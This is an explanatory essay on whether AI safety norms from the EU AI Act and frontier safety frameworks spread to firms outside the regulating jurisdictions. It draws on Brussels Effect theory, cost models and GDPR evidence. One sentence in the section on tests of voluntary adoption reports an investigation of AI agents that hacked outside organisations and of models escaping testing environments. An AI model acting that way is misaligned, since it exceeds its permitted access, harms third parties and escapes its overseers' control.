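# Will AI safety norms spread worldwide through voluntary adoption by firms outside the regulating jurisdictions?

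## What counts as voluntary adoption of an AI safety norm?

AI safety norms are rules and practices meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. For example, a developer may be expected to test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or an employer to have a person, not only a program, review the decision to reject a job applicant. Most written norms come from the European Union's AI Act, a general law passed in 2024, and from frontier safety frameworks, the policies for severe risks that the companies building the most capable models have published since 2023.

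Neither body of norms applies worldwide. The Act binds firms that sell into the EU or whose systems produce results for use there, and a company's own policy binds that company at most. Whether the norms become general practice therefore depends a good deal on firms, and parts of firms' business, that no such law covers. A firm adopts a norm voluntarily when it follows the norm in conduct on which no law imposes it. The definition refers to conduct rather than to whole firms because the same company can have a legal duty to its customers in Munich but not to those in Dallas.

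### The EU AI Act

The Act regulates uses of AI according to how much harm they could do. The top tier is banned, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine such practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and untargeted scraping of the internet to build facial recognition databases. High-risk systems are the next tier. Some are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as the AI in a surgical robot. Others are used for listed purposes, including sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan.

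Under the Act, most of the burden for high-risk systems falls on the provider, the firm that develops a system and markets it under its own name. Providers must continually manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, design the system so that people can oversee and overrule it, and reach adequate levels of accuracy and security. Before selling the system, they must show that it meets these requirements through a conformity assessment. Providers of hiring software carry out this assessment themselves, without an outside inspector. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer duties, chiefly to follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system.

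A lighter set of duties concerns transparency. Chatbots must tell users that they are AI, deepfakes must be labelled, and AI-generated content must carry machine-readable marks (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). There are exceptions, for instance where it is obvious that the user is talking to a machine, but researchers quoted in Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) doubt that "obvious" has a stable meaning. Most AI systems fall into none of these categories and carry few or no duties.

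The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include large language models such as GPT and Gemini. All providers of these models must document certain information for authorities and for firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Commission's examples of such risks include chemical and biological incidents, offensive hacking and loss of control over the model.

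These duties are broad, and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice describes how to meet them. According to the European Commission, two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, address every provider of a general-purpose model, while the third, on safety and security, is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. A provider that signs can cite the Code as its way of complying, and the Commission promises it less paperwork and more legal certainty. Most of the relevant providers have signed.

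Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must still satisfy the same articles of the Act by some other route. Under EU product law, a firm that follows an official "harmonised standard" has a presumption of conformity, meaning it counts as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. Signing the Code gives no such presumption, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, adds that the Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models that could provide one.

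### What applies in December 2026

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply in stages. In July 2026 the EU's legislators changed these stages with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), informally called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The dates below follow the amended text and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except the August 2027 entry, which comes from the law firm Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*.

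| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, and a duty to promote staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; the start of enforcement, including against providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking for generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
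| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the listed uses, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

The part of the Act with the most detailed demands on ordinary business software does not yet bind anyone. Those duties were due to apply to the listed uses in August 2026, but the amendment delayed them by sixteen months. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by saying that the technical standards and the national bodies that are to supervise compliance were both late. According to European Parliament Research, the standards organisations had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

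The amendment also exempts high-risk systems that are on the EU market before the Act's start date for them, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If a single unit was sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are exempt on the same terms. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The law has more force for general-purpose models. Their providers' duties have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, could not punish a breach. The Office can now demand information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to reduce a risk, impose a fine of up to 3% of global annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related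 to AI Act obligations for providers* lists these powers but calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" the Office's first tool of choice.

The Office still took its first formal step quickly. On 24 August 2026 it sent providers requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers. The Office is small for the job. A Commission official told Soares in July that it had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. National authorities police most other AI systems, except those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or embeds in a very large online platform.

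### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for testing its most capable models for severe risks and acting on the results. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The documents differ, and the companies revise them often, but all three share a basic design.

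For biological weapons, the framework begins with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk. The threshold might be that the model gives a person with basic scientific training substantial help in producing a dangerous pathogen. Developers then test how close a model is to the threshold. They ask it questions written by specialists, and some run trials that compare novices who plan the work with the model's help to novices who have only the internet. If the model reaches the threshold, or the developer cannot rule out that it has, the framework requires safeguards. These include filters that block dangerous answers and protection against theft of the model's parameters, because a thief who copies the parameters can run the model without the filters. Under the framework's decision rule, a developer whose safeguards are not ready holds back the release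 or, in stricter versions, stops training.

A weakness of this design is that the developer chooses the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the policy. A framework can therefore have serious work behind it or very little, and readers cannot tell which from the text alone.

No law anywhere required these frameworks when they first appeared. Now the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code commits its signatories to write and follow one, and California and New York have passed their own laws on the subject. A policy whose wording has hardly changed since 2024 may therefore now be part of one developer's legal compliance but still voluntary for another that those laws do not cover.

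### Four things called the Brussels Effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the phrase "Brussels Effect" for the EU's ability to regulate global markets without treaty or coercion. In her account, under certain conditions, companies that must follow an EU rule in Europe often find it easier to follow it everywhere. Others use the phrase for almost any EU influence abroad. In *EU AI Act*, Graham Greenleaf objects to this loose usage and distinguishes four effects: EU laws apply directly to foreign firms, legislatures copy EU law, companies extend EU rules to their operations elsewhere, and the EU influences treaties and technical standards.

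His first three categories are useful as they stand for a question about what firms choose to do. The fourth mixes routes that end in legislation with routes that do not. A more useful fourth category is adoption by firms with no EU business, whether they encounter the norm in a standard, a customer's contract or a competitor's practice.

An invented company makes the differences concrete. Larkfield, of Columbus, Ohio, sells software that reads CVs and ranks applicants.

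Suppose first that Larkfield sells to a retailer in Germany. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the Act applies to providers who place systems on the EU market, wherever they are established. The Act also applies to foreign providers and deployers when someone uses the system's output in the EU. Larkfield could therefore come under the Act without any European customers, if an employer in Texas used the software to rank applicants for its Dublin office. From December 2027, Larkfield would have to meet all the high-risk duties for this business, unless it was still selling an older version with an unchanged design. It would then be obeying a foreign law with extraterritorial reach, not adopting a norm voluntarily.

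Suppose that Chile, which Greenleaf gives as an example of a country emulating the Act, makes similar duties binding, and that Larkfield has customers in Santiago. The EU has influenced Chile's legislators, perhaps a great deal, but Larkfield is again doing what a law requires. Scholars call this spread of a norm through other countries' laws de jure diffusion.

Larkfield has a choice about its customers in Ohio and Texas. For the German retailer, it has built a log of every ranking, a screen where a recruiter can overrule the software, and a test for whether the rankings disadvantage women or older applicants. It could leave these features out of the American version, which is called differentiation. If it gives American customers the same protections, because one product is cheaper to maintain than two or because it expects American employers to like the extra features, it has adopted the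 norm voluntarily. This is called de facto diffusion, and it is what Bradford's phrase originally described.

A firm can apply some of the AI Act's duties worldwide and others only in Europe. For example, it may improve the training data for the single model that all its customers use, but include an override screen only in the European version. A claim that a firm "applies the AI Act worldwide" is therefore clear only if it specifies which duties are meant.

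Finally, if Larkfield had no European business, not even the Dublin office, it might still adopt the Act's risk-management process because a large customer requires it by contract, an insurer asks about it, or its managers expect American law to move the same way. A small supplier may feel that it has no choice, but the adoption is still voluntary in the sense that matters here, since no law applies the norm to what the firm is doing. Larkfield's own ties to the EU market cannot explain this adoption. Evidence that multinationals extend EU rules to all their customers is therefore a poor guide to whether a purely American, Indian or Brazilian firm will adopt them.

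### Three tests

Voluntary adoption may change very little. Adoption is symbolic when a firm has the policy, signature or certificate but its practice stays the same, and substantive when its practice changes in the way the norm intends. For example, Larkfield might publish a page on responsible hiring and obtain a certificate while its recruiter customers never learn that the override screen exists. Organisational researchers call this gap between formal policy and daily practice decoupling. They also use the word for a gap between practice and results. If recruiters open the screen for every rejected applicant but approve the software's ranking within seconds, practice has changed but the applicants are no better off.

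A case counts as voluntary adoption if the firm was not required to adopt the norm, adopted it outside the jurisdiction that made the rule, and changed its practice.

Whether the law requires a firm to follow a norm depends on the particular duty, the date and every law that applies, not only the EU's. New York City, for example, already requires an annual bias audit of automated hiring tools, so an audit that Larkfield commissions for an employer there is not evidence of European influence. A firm that meets the high-risk duties in Germany today is a year ahead of the law, but it may only be preparing for the deadline. The Act also excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, and the limits of that exclusion are unclear. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (October 2026) reported that the EU was investigating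 OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Until someone settles that, it is hard to say whether precautions inside the laboratory are voluntary.

The second question is simple for Larkfield, since one can compare its German product with its Texan one. It is harder for general-purpose models. A developer usually trains and tests a model once and then offers it in many countries, so a test that EU law requires also protects users in Texas. That spillover has value, but the developer hasn't made a separate decision to extend the norm. Developers can, however, vary filters, monitoring and content labels by country, and they can choose which models to offer in Europe at all. Their use of these measures outside the EU, and their treatment of any model they keep off the EU market,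 are much better evidence of voluntary adoption.

To tell whether adopting a norm changed a firm's practice, one needs to know what the firm did before and what it would have done anyway. A developer that was already testing whether its models could help people make biological weapons in 2023, and signed the EU's Code in 2025, may have changed its paperwork more than its testing. But a developer has changed its practice if it ran no such tests until it signed and then delayed a release because of the results.

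## When does a firm apply one strict rule everywhere?

A firm may spend more than it has to if it gives customers in Texas protections that only European law requires. The main theories of why firms do this grew out of American rules on car emissions.

### The California effect

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel argued that trade can make regulation stricter. He called this the California effect, after the state that has often set tighter limits on car emissions than the rest of the country. His argument challenged the common belief that free trade weakens regulation because governments relax their rules to compete for investment. American states once competed in a similar way to offer company managers the most convenient corporate law, and Delaware won.

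*Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) describes how foreign manufacturers redesign their exports to keep selling in a large, rich market after its government adopts a strict rule. Once they have paid for the redesign, they want their own government to adopt the same rule, because they could then save money by making more similar products for both markets. Rivals that sell only at home would also have to catch up. The exporters therefore lobby for the stricter law, often alongside environmental groups that want it for different reasons.

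This route ends in legislation. In *Cost-Based California Effects*, the legal scholar Jens Frankenreiter (2022) points out that Vogel never suggested that California's rules led carmakers to redesign the cars they sold in states without similar rules. Later writers did, including Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, whom Frankenreiter quotes. They wrote that General Motors would build to the Californian standard for the whole country because a special car for California would cost more. In *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, Perkins and Neumayer (2012) found that developing countries that export cars and parts to countries with strict emission standards tend to have stricter standards themselves. This supports Vogel's claim about laws, but not the later claim about voluntary redesign.

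Vogel also expected the effect to work mainly for rules about products. Vogel and Kagan cite Fritz Scharpf's example of steel, where a buyer cannot distinguish steel from a dirty furnace from steel made with the most expensive emission controls. A foreign rule about furnaces therefore gives a steelmaker no commercial reason to change its own furnaces. Vogel and Kagan allow for exceptions, since a multinational that already runs clean factories may improve its reputation by pressing for tougher factory rules in other countries where it operates.

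### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, made the firm's own choice central. A shorter version of her argument, Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, sets out five conditions for the Brussels Effect, which apply to any would-be global regulator but which she thinks only the EU currently meets:

1. Market size: the EU market must be worth more to the firm than the cost of adapting to its rules, or the firm will leave.
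2. Regulatory capacity: the EU must have the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish breaches, or firms can ignore the rules even in Europe.
3. Stringency: the EU rule must be the strictest, because a firm that meets the strictest rule can usually sell the same product everywhere.
4. Inelastic targets: the rule must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, because investors can take their capital elsewhere.
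5. Non-divisibility: the firm must find it illegal, impractical or uneconomic to follow different rules in different markets, or it will sell a laxer version outside the EU.

The first four conditions secure compliance only within Europe, and compliance elsewhere depends on the fifth. In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) describes the fifth condition as doing "the most analytical work".

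Non-divisibility can be legal, technical or economic. Bradford's example of the legal kind is the proposed $42 billion merger of General Electric and Honeywell. American authorities had cleared it, but the EU prohibited it in 2001, and two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Non-divisibility is technical when a firm cannot practically separate its operations, which Bradford thought was true of Google's data collection. It is economic when the firm could make two versions but making only one is cheaper. Many products and practices are divisible in all three respects. Film distributors gave DVDs region codes to vary prices and content between markets, and a multinational can easily pay different minimum wages in different countries.

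Only economic non-divisibility leaves the firm a real choice. General Electric could not complete the merger, so it was not choosing to adopt a European norm in America. A company that follows an EU rule in Texas to save money may dislike the rule, and Bradford says such firms would often prefer a laxer one, but the company could legally offer Texans something else.

### One version or two

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) turns the fifth condition into a comparison of costs. The AI Act was still a draft at the time, but the comparison does not depend on the law's details.

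In their account, a firm facing a new EU rule makes two decisions. It first decides whether to stay in the EU market, based on how much it can still earn there once the rule has raised its costs and perhaps made its product less attractive. It may also launch elsewhere first and enter Europe later. If it stays, it must build a compliant version for Europe and then decide whether to sell that version elsewhere too or maintain a second one.

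A firm that sells one version everywhere earns, outside the EU, its revenue from the compliant product minus the variable cost of compliance, meaning the part of the cost that rises with the number of customers. A firm with two versions earns its revenue from the non-compliant product, minus whatever variable compliance costs local laws impose, minus the cost of running two versions, minus the fixed cost of making the second version meet local laws. Rearranging the terms gives a simple rule. One version is more profitable when

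*L* + *V* < *D* + *F*

where

- *L* is the revenue the firm loses outside the EU by selling the compliant version there instead of a non-compliant one;
- *V* is the extra variable cost of compliance outside the EU;
- *D* is the cost of running two versions, including duplicate development and upkeep and the work of determining which customers should get which version;
- *F* is the fixed cost of meeting other jurisdictions' rules separately.

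The fixed cost of complying with the EU rule does not count for or against applying that rule everywhere, because the firm has already accepted that cost by staying in Europe.

In this example, Larkfield, the invented Ohio company whose software ranks job applicants, keeps its German customers when the AI Act's high-risk duties begin to apply. The figures below are also invented, and each covers one year.

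To meet the Act's requirements on data quality, Larkfield retrains its ranking model on a broader set of applications. It loses €2m in revenue from American employers who preferred the old rankings and leave, and spends €1m monitoring the new model for its remaining American customers. Keeping the old model alongside the new one would cost €5m, because Larkfield would need two sets of data, two rounds of testing and more engineers. It therefore sells the retrained model everywhere, at a total cost of €3m, and is €2m better off than if it kept both.

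Larkfield meets another duty, on human oversight, by requiring a recruiter to confirm every rejection. Many American customers bought the software to avoid this work and would cancel if they had to do it, costing Larkfield €20m in revenue. Removing the step from the American version costs €0.5m. Even if the step cost nothing to operate, imposing it on everyone would lose Larkfield a net €19.5m, so it keeps two versions.

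The result can change as the firm grows. Lost revenue and variable costs tend to rise with sales outside the EU, but much of the cost of a second version does not. If Larkfield's American business grew tenfold, the €3m cost of using only the retrained model could become €30m, and maintaining the old model for €5m would be much cheaper.

For this reason Frankenreiter predicts that, other things being equal, a firm is more likely to apply the strict rule everywhere if it is smaller or earns more of its revenue in the strict jurisdiction. Siegmann and Anderljung think large companies are more likely to do so, partly because they can spread the fixed cost of compliance over more European sales and so are less likely to leave Europe. They also argue that when a few companies dominate an industry, all of them can choose a single version without putting any of them at a disadvantage. They cite Google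 and Facebook, which both applied the EU's code of conduct on online hate speech worldwide. A small firm is thus more likely to leave Europe, but if it stays it has less to gain from a second version.

### What the comparison leaves out

For simplicity, Siegmann and Anderljung explicitly assume that a product that complies with EU rules also complies with everyone else's. They also say they mostly ignore differences in verification costs, the costs of proving compliance to regulators. Including these would, if anything, favour a single version, because the firm could reuse its European documents.

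The first assumption matters more. If two countries' rules contradict each other, a firm that wants to sell in both has to make two versions, whatever the cost. If each country is stricter in a different respect, the firm can still make one product, but it has to follow the strictest parts of both laws, not just the EU standard. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, doubts that complying with the AI Act would always satisfy laws elsewhere.

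The comparison also starts from a firm with a single product, but many firms already have several. A bank that adapts its services to each country's financial law has already paid for separate versions, so when a new EU rule arrives, it can upgrade the European one and leave the others alone. Laws that require companies to store citizens' data within the country have a similar effect, since they already force firms to separate their operations.

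### Early and late forks

For software, the cost of running two versions depends heavily on where in development they separate. Siegmann and Anderljung call this separation a fork. AI developers typically choose a design, collect data, train a model, perhaps adapt it to a particular use, test it, and deliver it through an interface. If a rule requires different training data, the fork comes early, and a developer that wants two versions must repeat nearly all the later work. If the rule requires only a different message on the screen, the fork comes at the end, and the versions share everything else.

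Early forking also sacrifices economies of scale. Training a model is expensive, but serving it to one more customer is comparatively cheap, so a developer does best to spread the training cost over as many customers as possible. Splitting customers between two models leaves fewer to pay for each. It may also leave less usage data for improving each model, and many AI products depend on such data to improve.

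Making a separate version of a product for one region can be cheap when the versions diverge late in production, even for a car. When the EU revised its rules on driver assistance in 2018, Tesla reduced the functions of its Autopilot system in Europe through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Building two engines would cost a carmaker much more. Chatbot developers can make a similarly late change by showing a notice that says "you are talking to a chatbot" only to visitors with European internet addresses.

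The wording of a rule does not always determine the stage at which a developer splits its product into regional versions. A developer told to reduce bias might collect new data and train a new model, or might adjust a finished one. The second method, if it works well enough, makes it much cheaper to confine the improvement to Europe. Better engineering can therefore reduce the spread of a norm. Bradford allows for this, noting that companies that cannot yet separate their services by market have an incentive to develop the technology to do so.

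Even when a product would have to fork early, a firm may keep separate versions if following the strict rule everywhere has high variable costs. Copying software costs little, but some rules require staff. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 estimate that Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators, and they expect such numbers to rise almost in proportion to users unless the company can automate the work. If a duty of human oversight requires a developer to employ reviewers, extending it worldwide means hiring many more.

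Firms can offer separate versions of an online service more easily than it once seemed. If websites could not tell where their visitors were, they would have to treat everyone alike. Frankenreiter argues that location technology has largely solved this problem, and that most governments do not apply their laws to a service that has taken reasonable steps to keep their residents out. Siegmann and Anderljung also expect the cost of identifying European customers to be low, though it would rise if regulators punished firms heavily for mistakes.

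### Motives other than cost

A firm may apply a strict rule everywhere even when offering a second version elsewhere would cost almost nothing. Frankenreiter therefore separates "cost-based" California effects, in which the firm wants to avoid the expense of treating customers differently, from adoption for other reasons. He calls adoption for other reasons "voluntary compliance", although the law doesn't require cost-based adoption either.

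Customer demand is the simplest of these other reasons. If American employers prefer the version of Larkfield's software with a test for bias, selling it to them raises revenue, so *L* is negative. Selling one version everywhere can then be more profitable even if *D* and *F* are both zero.

A firm whose customers will pay for a safer product could have sold them one before any law required it. Frankenreiter offers three explanations of what the law changes. The law may make people aware of a problem they had not thought about. It may help buyers who cannot judge quality themselves, as a private certificate would. Or it may force the firm to pay a fixed cost that the extra sales elsewhere would never have justified. Suppose a bias test costs €4m to develop and would bring in €1m from American customers over its lifetime. Larkfield would not develop it for them alone, but once the EU requires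 the test, the €1m is almost pure gain.

The explanation about quality is especially plausible for AI. Siegmann and Anderljung think some AI systems are "credence goods", the economic term for products whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. An employer can see whether hiring software is fast but may never learn whether it unfairly rejected good applicants. Compliance with EU law could then signal quality, though the signal is more valuable in some regions than in others. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, buyers in Australia and New Zealand treat the EU's CE mark, the label for products that meet its safety rules, as a sign of quality, but buyers elsewhere may not accept the higher price or missing features of compliant products.

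A double standard can also damage a firm's reputation. Bradford argues that some firms cannot risk customers thinking they are protected less than Europeans. Critics have attacked Nestlé for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries, and Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that AI companies are especially exposed to such criticism because the press watches them closely and their own employees have organised protests. This motive is strong only when outsiders can see the difference. Journalists can easily compare what a chatbot displays in Paris and in Chicago, but it is harder for them to find out whether its developer reviewed both versions equally carefully.

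Habits within a firm are harder to fit into a formula. A company that has taught its engineers one review procedure, and requires it for every launch, may keep using it worldwide without calculating whether an exception for Texas would save money. Siegmann and Anderljung come close to this point when they discuss quality management systems, the procedures a firm uses to control its work. A firm with one such system must decide whether to upgrade it or create a second, but a firm that already has two can upgrade only the European one, so each has a reason to keep the arrangement it has.

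### Why the motive matters

A firm's motive for applying one rule everywhere determines what would make it stop. Larkfield uses its retrained model in America because a second model would cost €5m. If better tools cut that cost to €2m, a second model would cost less than the €3m Larkfield loses by using only one. American applicants would then lose the benefit of the broader data, even though neither the EU law nor Larkfield's opinion of it had changed.

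Adoption that rests on demand or reputation would survive that fall in cost, but Frankenreiter notes that a firm can more easily reverse its decision where separate versions are cheap. A company that advertises European protections to please American customers can withdraw them within weeks if those customers lose interest or American politicians start attacking firms for following foreign rules, whereas a company facing an early fork would first have to build another product.

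The firm's motive also affects who benefits. Customers outside the EU generally gain when they want the stricter product and will pay for it. If the firm is only avoiding the cost of a second version, those customers may have to pay more for protections they do not value, while European customers benefit from the larger scale of production.

Firms rarely have to disclose why they apply one rule everywhere, and a company that does so to save money has an incentive to call it a matter of principle. Frankenreiter found, in a study of privacy policies, that most American online services gave Europeans more protection than Americans, and doubts that cost was the main reason the others treated everyone alike. The best clue to a firm's motive is how it handles a duty that it could cheaply have confined to Europe. If it also shows the chatbot notice to users in Texas, for example, the cost of a second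 version is unlikely to be the reason.

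## Did the GDPR change how firms treat people outside Europe?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018 and soon became a standard example of the Brussels Effect. Under the GDPR, a firm needs a legal ground, often the person's consent, to collect or use personal data. People can ask a firm to show them their data, correct it, erase it or pass it to another firm. A firm that breaks these rules can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under earlier national laws, the maximum fine ranged from €12,000 to €600,000.

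In the spring of 2018 Google, Facebook and several other large companies rewrote their privacy policies to comply with the GDPR and applied the new versions to users everywhere, although American federal law required nothing similar. Studies of much larger samples of websites later found that most American sites did not do the same. Many commentators had concluded from the large companies' example that European law now governed how American companies treated Americans.

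### Who had a choice

Some people outside Europe have GDPR rights by law. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, distinguish four cases by the location of the website and of its visitor. A website based in the EU must apply the law to all its visitors, so a shoe shop in Berlin owes a customer in Texas the right to have her data erased. A website based elsewhere must apply the law to visitors in the EU if it offers them goods or services or monitors their behaviour. The law does not apply when both the website and the visitor are outside the EU, so only this case can show voluntary adoption.

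Companies can sometimes change which users the GDPR covers. Before it took effect, Facebook switched the provider of its service in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East from its European subsidiary to an American one. Frankenreiter notes that some commentators saw this mainly as a way to avoid European enforcement over those users' data. Facebook could still promise these users the same privacy as Europeans, but they could no longer rely on European regulators to enforce that promise.

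### What American websites promised

Frankenreiter's study is the most detailed test of these promises. Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from late November 2017 to October 2019. Of these sites, 357 were among the most visited in the United States, excluding any run by EU-based firms, which must follow the GDPR for all their users, wherever they live. The other 336 were popular sites in Germany and the United Kingdom, which was then still in the EU.

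The American policies gained almost 20% new text on average in the two weeks around 25 May 2018, far more than at any other time in the study. However, 37% of the sites added nothing between April and July, and only 18% rewrote as much as Google and Facebook did. Among 67 services with separate American and European policies, the European one gained 13.7 percentage points more new text on average.

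Frankenreiter describes three patterns, illustrated by Google, Amazon and Pinterest. Google gave everyone essentially the same new privacy policy and the same protections. Amazon changed the policy on its European sites on 22 May 2018 and left the American one unchanged. The new European text suggests that Amazon stopped tracking emails there, but American customers received no such assurance. Pinterest showed everyone the same document, but one clause gives the rights to see, correct, delete and move data only to users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). A program that only compared texts would group Pinterest with Google.

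To find such clauses, researchers read the April and October 2018 versions of the policies of 150 of the American sites and 96 of the European ones. They checked nine GDPR requirements, seven about people's rights and two about the legal ground for collecting data. For each, they recorded whether the policy met it for everyone, only for Europeans or not at all. The October results follow.

| Whose protection | Average number of requirements met, out of nine | Sites that met more than half |
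|---|---|---|
| European users of European sites | 6.13 | 76% (73 of 96) |
| European users of American sites | 2.98 | 34.7% (52 of 150) |
| American users of American sites | 1.23 | 6.7% (10 of 150) |

Between April and October, 44 of the 150 American sites improved the protection they promised to Americans, while 10 reduced it. But 58 sites, or 39%, promised Europeans more than Americans. Frankenreiter's conclusion that most American services favour Europeans holds for the sites that strengthened their policies, but many of the others promised little protection to anyone.

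A firm might treat people better or worse than its policy says. Frankenreiter thinks large deviations are rare, because the US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its own policy. The privacy professionals he interviewed also dismissed the idea that services give Americans rights that their policies reserve for Europeans. Facebook, however, allegedly treated many Americans worse than it had promised. It announced in April 2018 that it would use facial recognition only if people turned it on. Europeans did have to opt in, but according to a US government complaint, Facebook turned the feature on automatically for many Americans. This was part of the alleged misconduct that led to a $5 billion settlement in 2019.

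### One policy for everyone

Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, seem to contradict this. They found that 75% of the firms they studied showed the same policy on their American and European websites. Their sample was 177 firms across various markets, according to *Catching Spills*, an NYU Law interview with the two researchers.

The two studies disagree less than they appear to. In Frankenreiter's sample, 92 of the 150 American sites, or 61%, did not favour Europeans. But only ten sites promised Americans more than half of the GDPR's protections, so at least 82 of those 92 promised everyone half or fewer. A firm that uses one policy everywhere may therefore offer everyone weak protection, or its policy may have a clause like Pinterest's, which gives people different rights under the same wording. The 75% figure therefore does not measure how many firms gave Americans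 European rights, and Davis told NYU Law that many American policies still fell short of the GDPR. The samples also differ, because Frankenreiter chose the most visited websites.

The researchers also disagree about motives. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis consider their findings consistent with the theory that firms extend European rules to avoid the cost of separate versions. Marotta-Wurgler told NYU Law that firms were more likely to extend provisions that were cheap to comply with. But this does not show that separate versions were costly, since a firm might extend a right to Americans because it is cheap to honour, even if withholding it would have been just as easy.

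To test the theory more directly, Frankenreiter predicted that smaller firms and those with more European business would be more likely to treat everyone alike. Among the 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies for at least some users, the share of European visitors made no clear difference, and larger sites were more likely than smaller ones to give everyone the same rights. Using a statistical model, he estimated the probability of doing so at 24% for an online shop with about 22 million monthly visitors and 40% for one with 113 million.

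The probability was 81% for a dating or adult site of the smaller size. Keeping two policies costs such a site no more than it costs a shop, but its users have an obvious reason to care about privacy, so customer demand is a more plausible explanation. Frankenreiter suggests that the largest companies may have wanted to reassure customers who distrust powerful firms, or to persuade American regulators that the country needed no new privacy law. These motives are conjectures, and seventy sites are not many, but the pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if firms were avoiding the cost of separate versions.

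Counting websites can understate how many people benefit. Four of the five biggest online services applied their new policies worldwide, and people spend much more time on those services than on a typical site. But firms could later narrow these promises. In April 2018, Airbnb's policy said that any user could ask the company to erase their personal information. In January 2019, the company limited this option to users "in certain jurisdictions".

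### European offices and compliance staff

Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found that a firm's physical presence in the EU was the strongest predictor of whether it extended GDPR protections to Americans. They also considered whether firms did so for fear of punishment if an American policy somehow applied to a European resident, but the data did not support this explanation.

They suggest that compliance staff spread the norm to the United States. A company with an office in Dublin or Paris employs lawyers there who deal with the GDPR every day. These lawyers share documents and expertise with their American colleagues and persuade them that the law is important. Marotta-Wurgler told NYU Law that earlier research had hardly discussed this route.

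The evidence for this is indirect, because the researchers observed where firms had offices but not what their lawyers discussed. Firms with European offices probably also have more European customers. And when a European office handles Americans' data itself, the GDPR may apply, as it does to the Berlin shoe shop, so some of what looks like a spillover may be legal compliance. But if European sales were the whole explanation, the share of European visitors would probably have mattered in Frankenreiter's study, and it did not clearly matter.

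Staff could also spread habits that no privacy policy mentions. Frankenreiter cites a suggestion by the legal scholars Meg Leta Jones and Margot Kaminski that companies may apply their internal compliance routines to everyone's data even if they give individual rights only to Europeans. For example, a company that reviews new products for privacy risks might review them all the same way. His method, like any study of published policies, could not detect this. If the norm spreads mainly through colleagues, it will reach multinationals much more easily than firms with no staff in Europe.

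### What websites did

A privacy policy states what a firm promises to do, but outsiders can also observe part of what its website does. Web pages usually load material such as advertisements, videos and visitor-counting tools from other companies' servers. Those companies can collect information about the visitor, and many also store a cookie, a small file that lets them recognise the same browser later.

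Peukert and colleagues counted the third-party domains that 110,706 websites contacted between May 2017 and November 2018. About 62% of the sites were based outside the EU and had no EU audience, so the GDPR did not apply to them. The number of domains fell just after the law took effect, even on these sites. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, reported a fall of 8.1% for sites with an EU audience and 2.4% for all others. For domains that set cookies, the falls were 12.8% and 5.5%.

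The GDPR gave websites a reason to cut these connections, because it can make a website jointly responsible for what an outside company does with visitors' data. Removing an advertising network from the page removes that risk. But the researchers point out that firms outside the EU were unsure whether the law applied to them. Some firms that it did not bind may have acted because they thought it might, which would make their choice less voluntary than it now looks.

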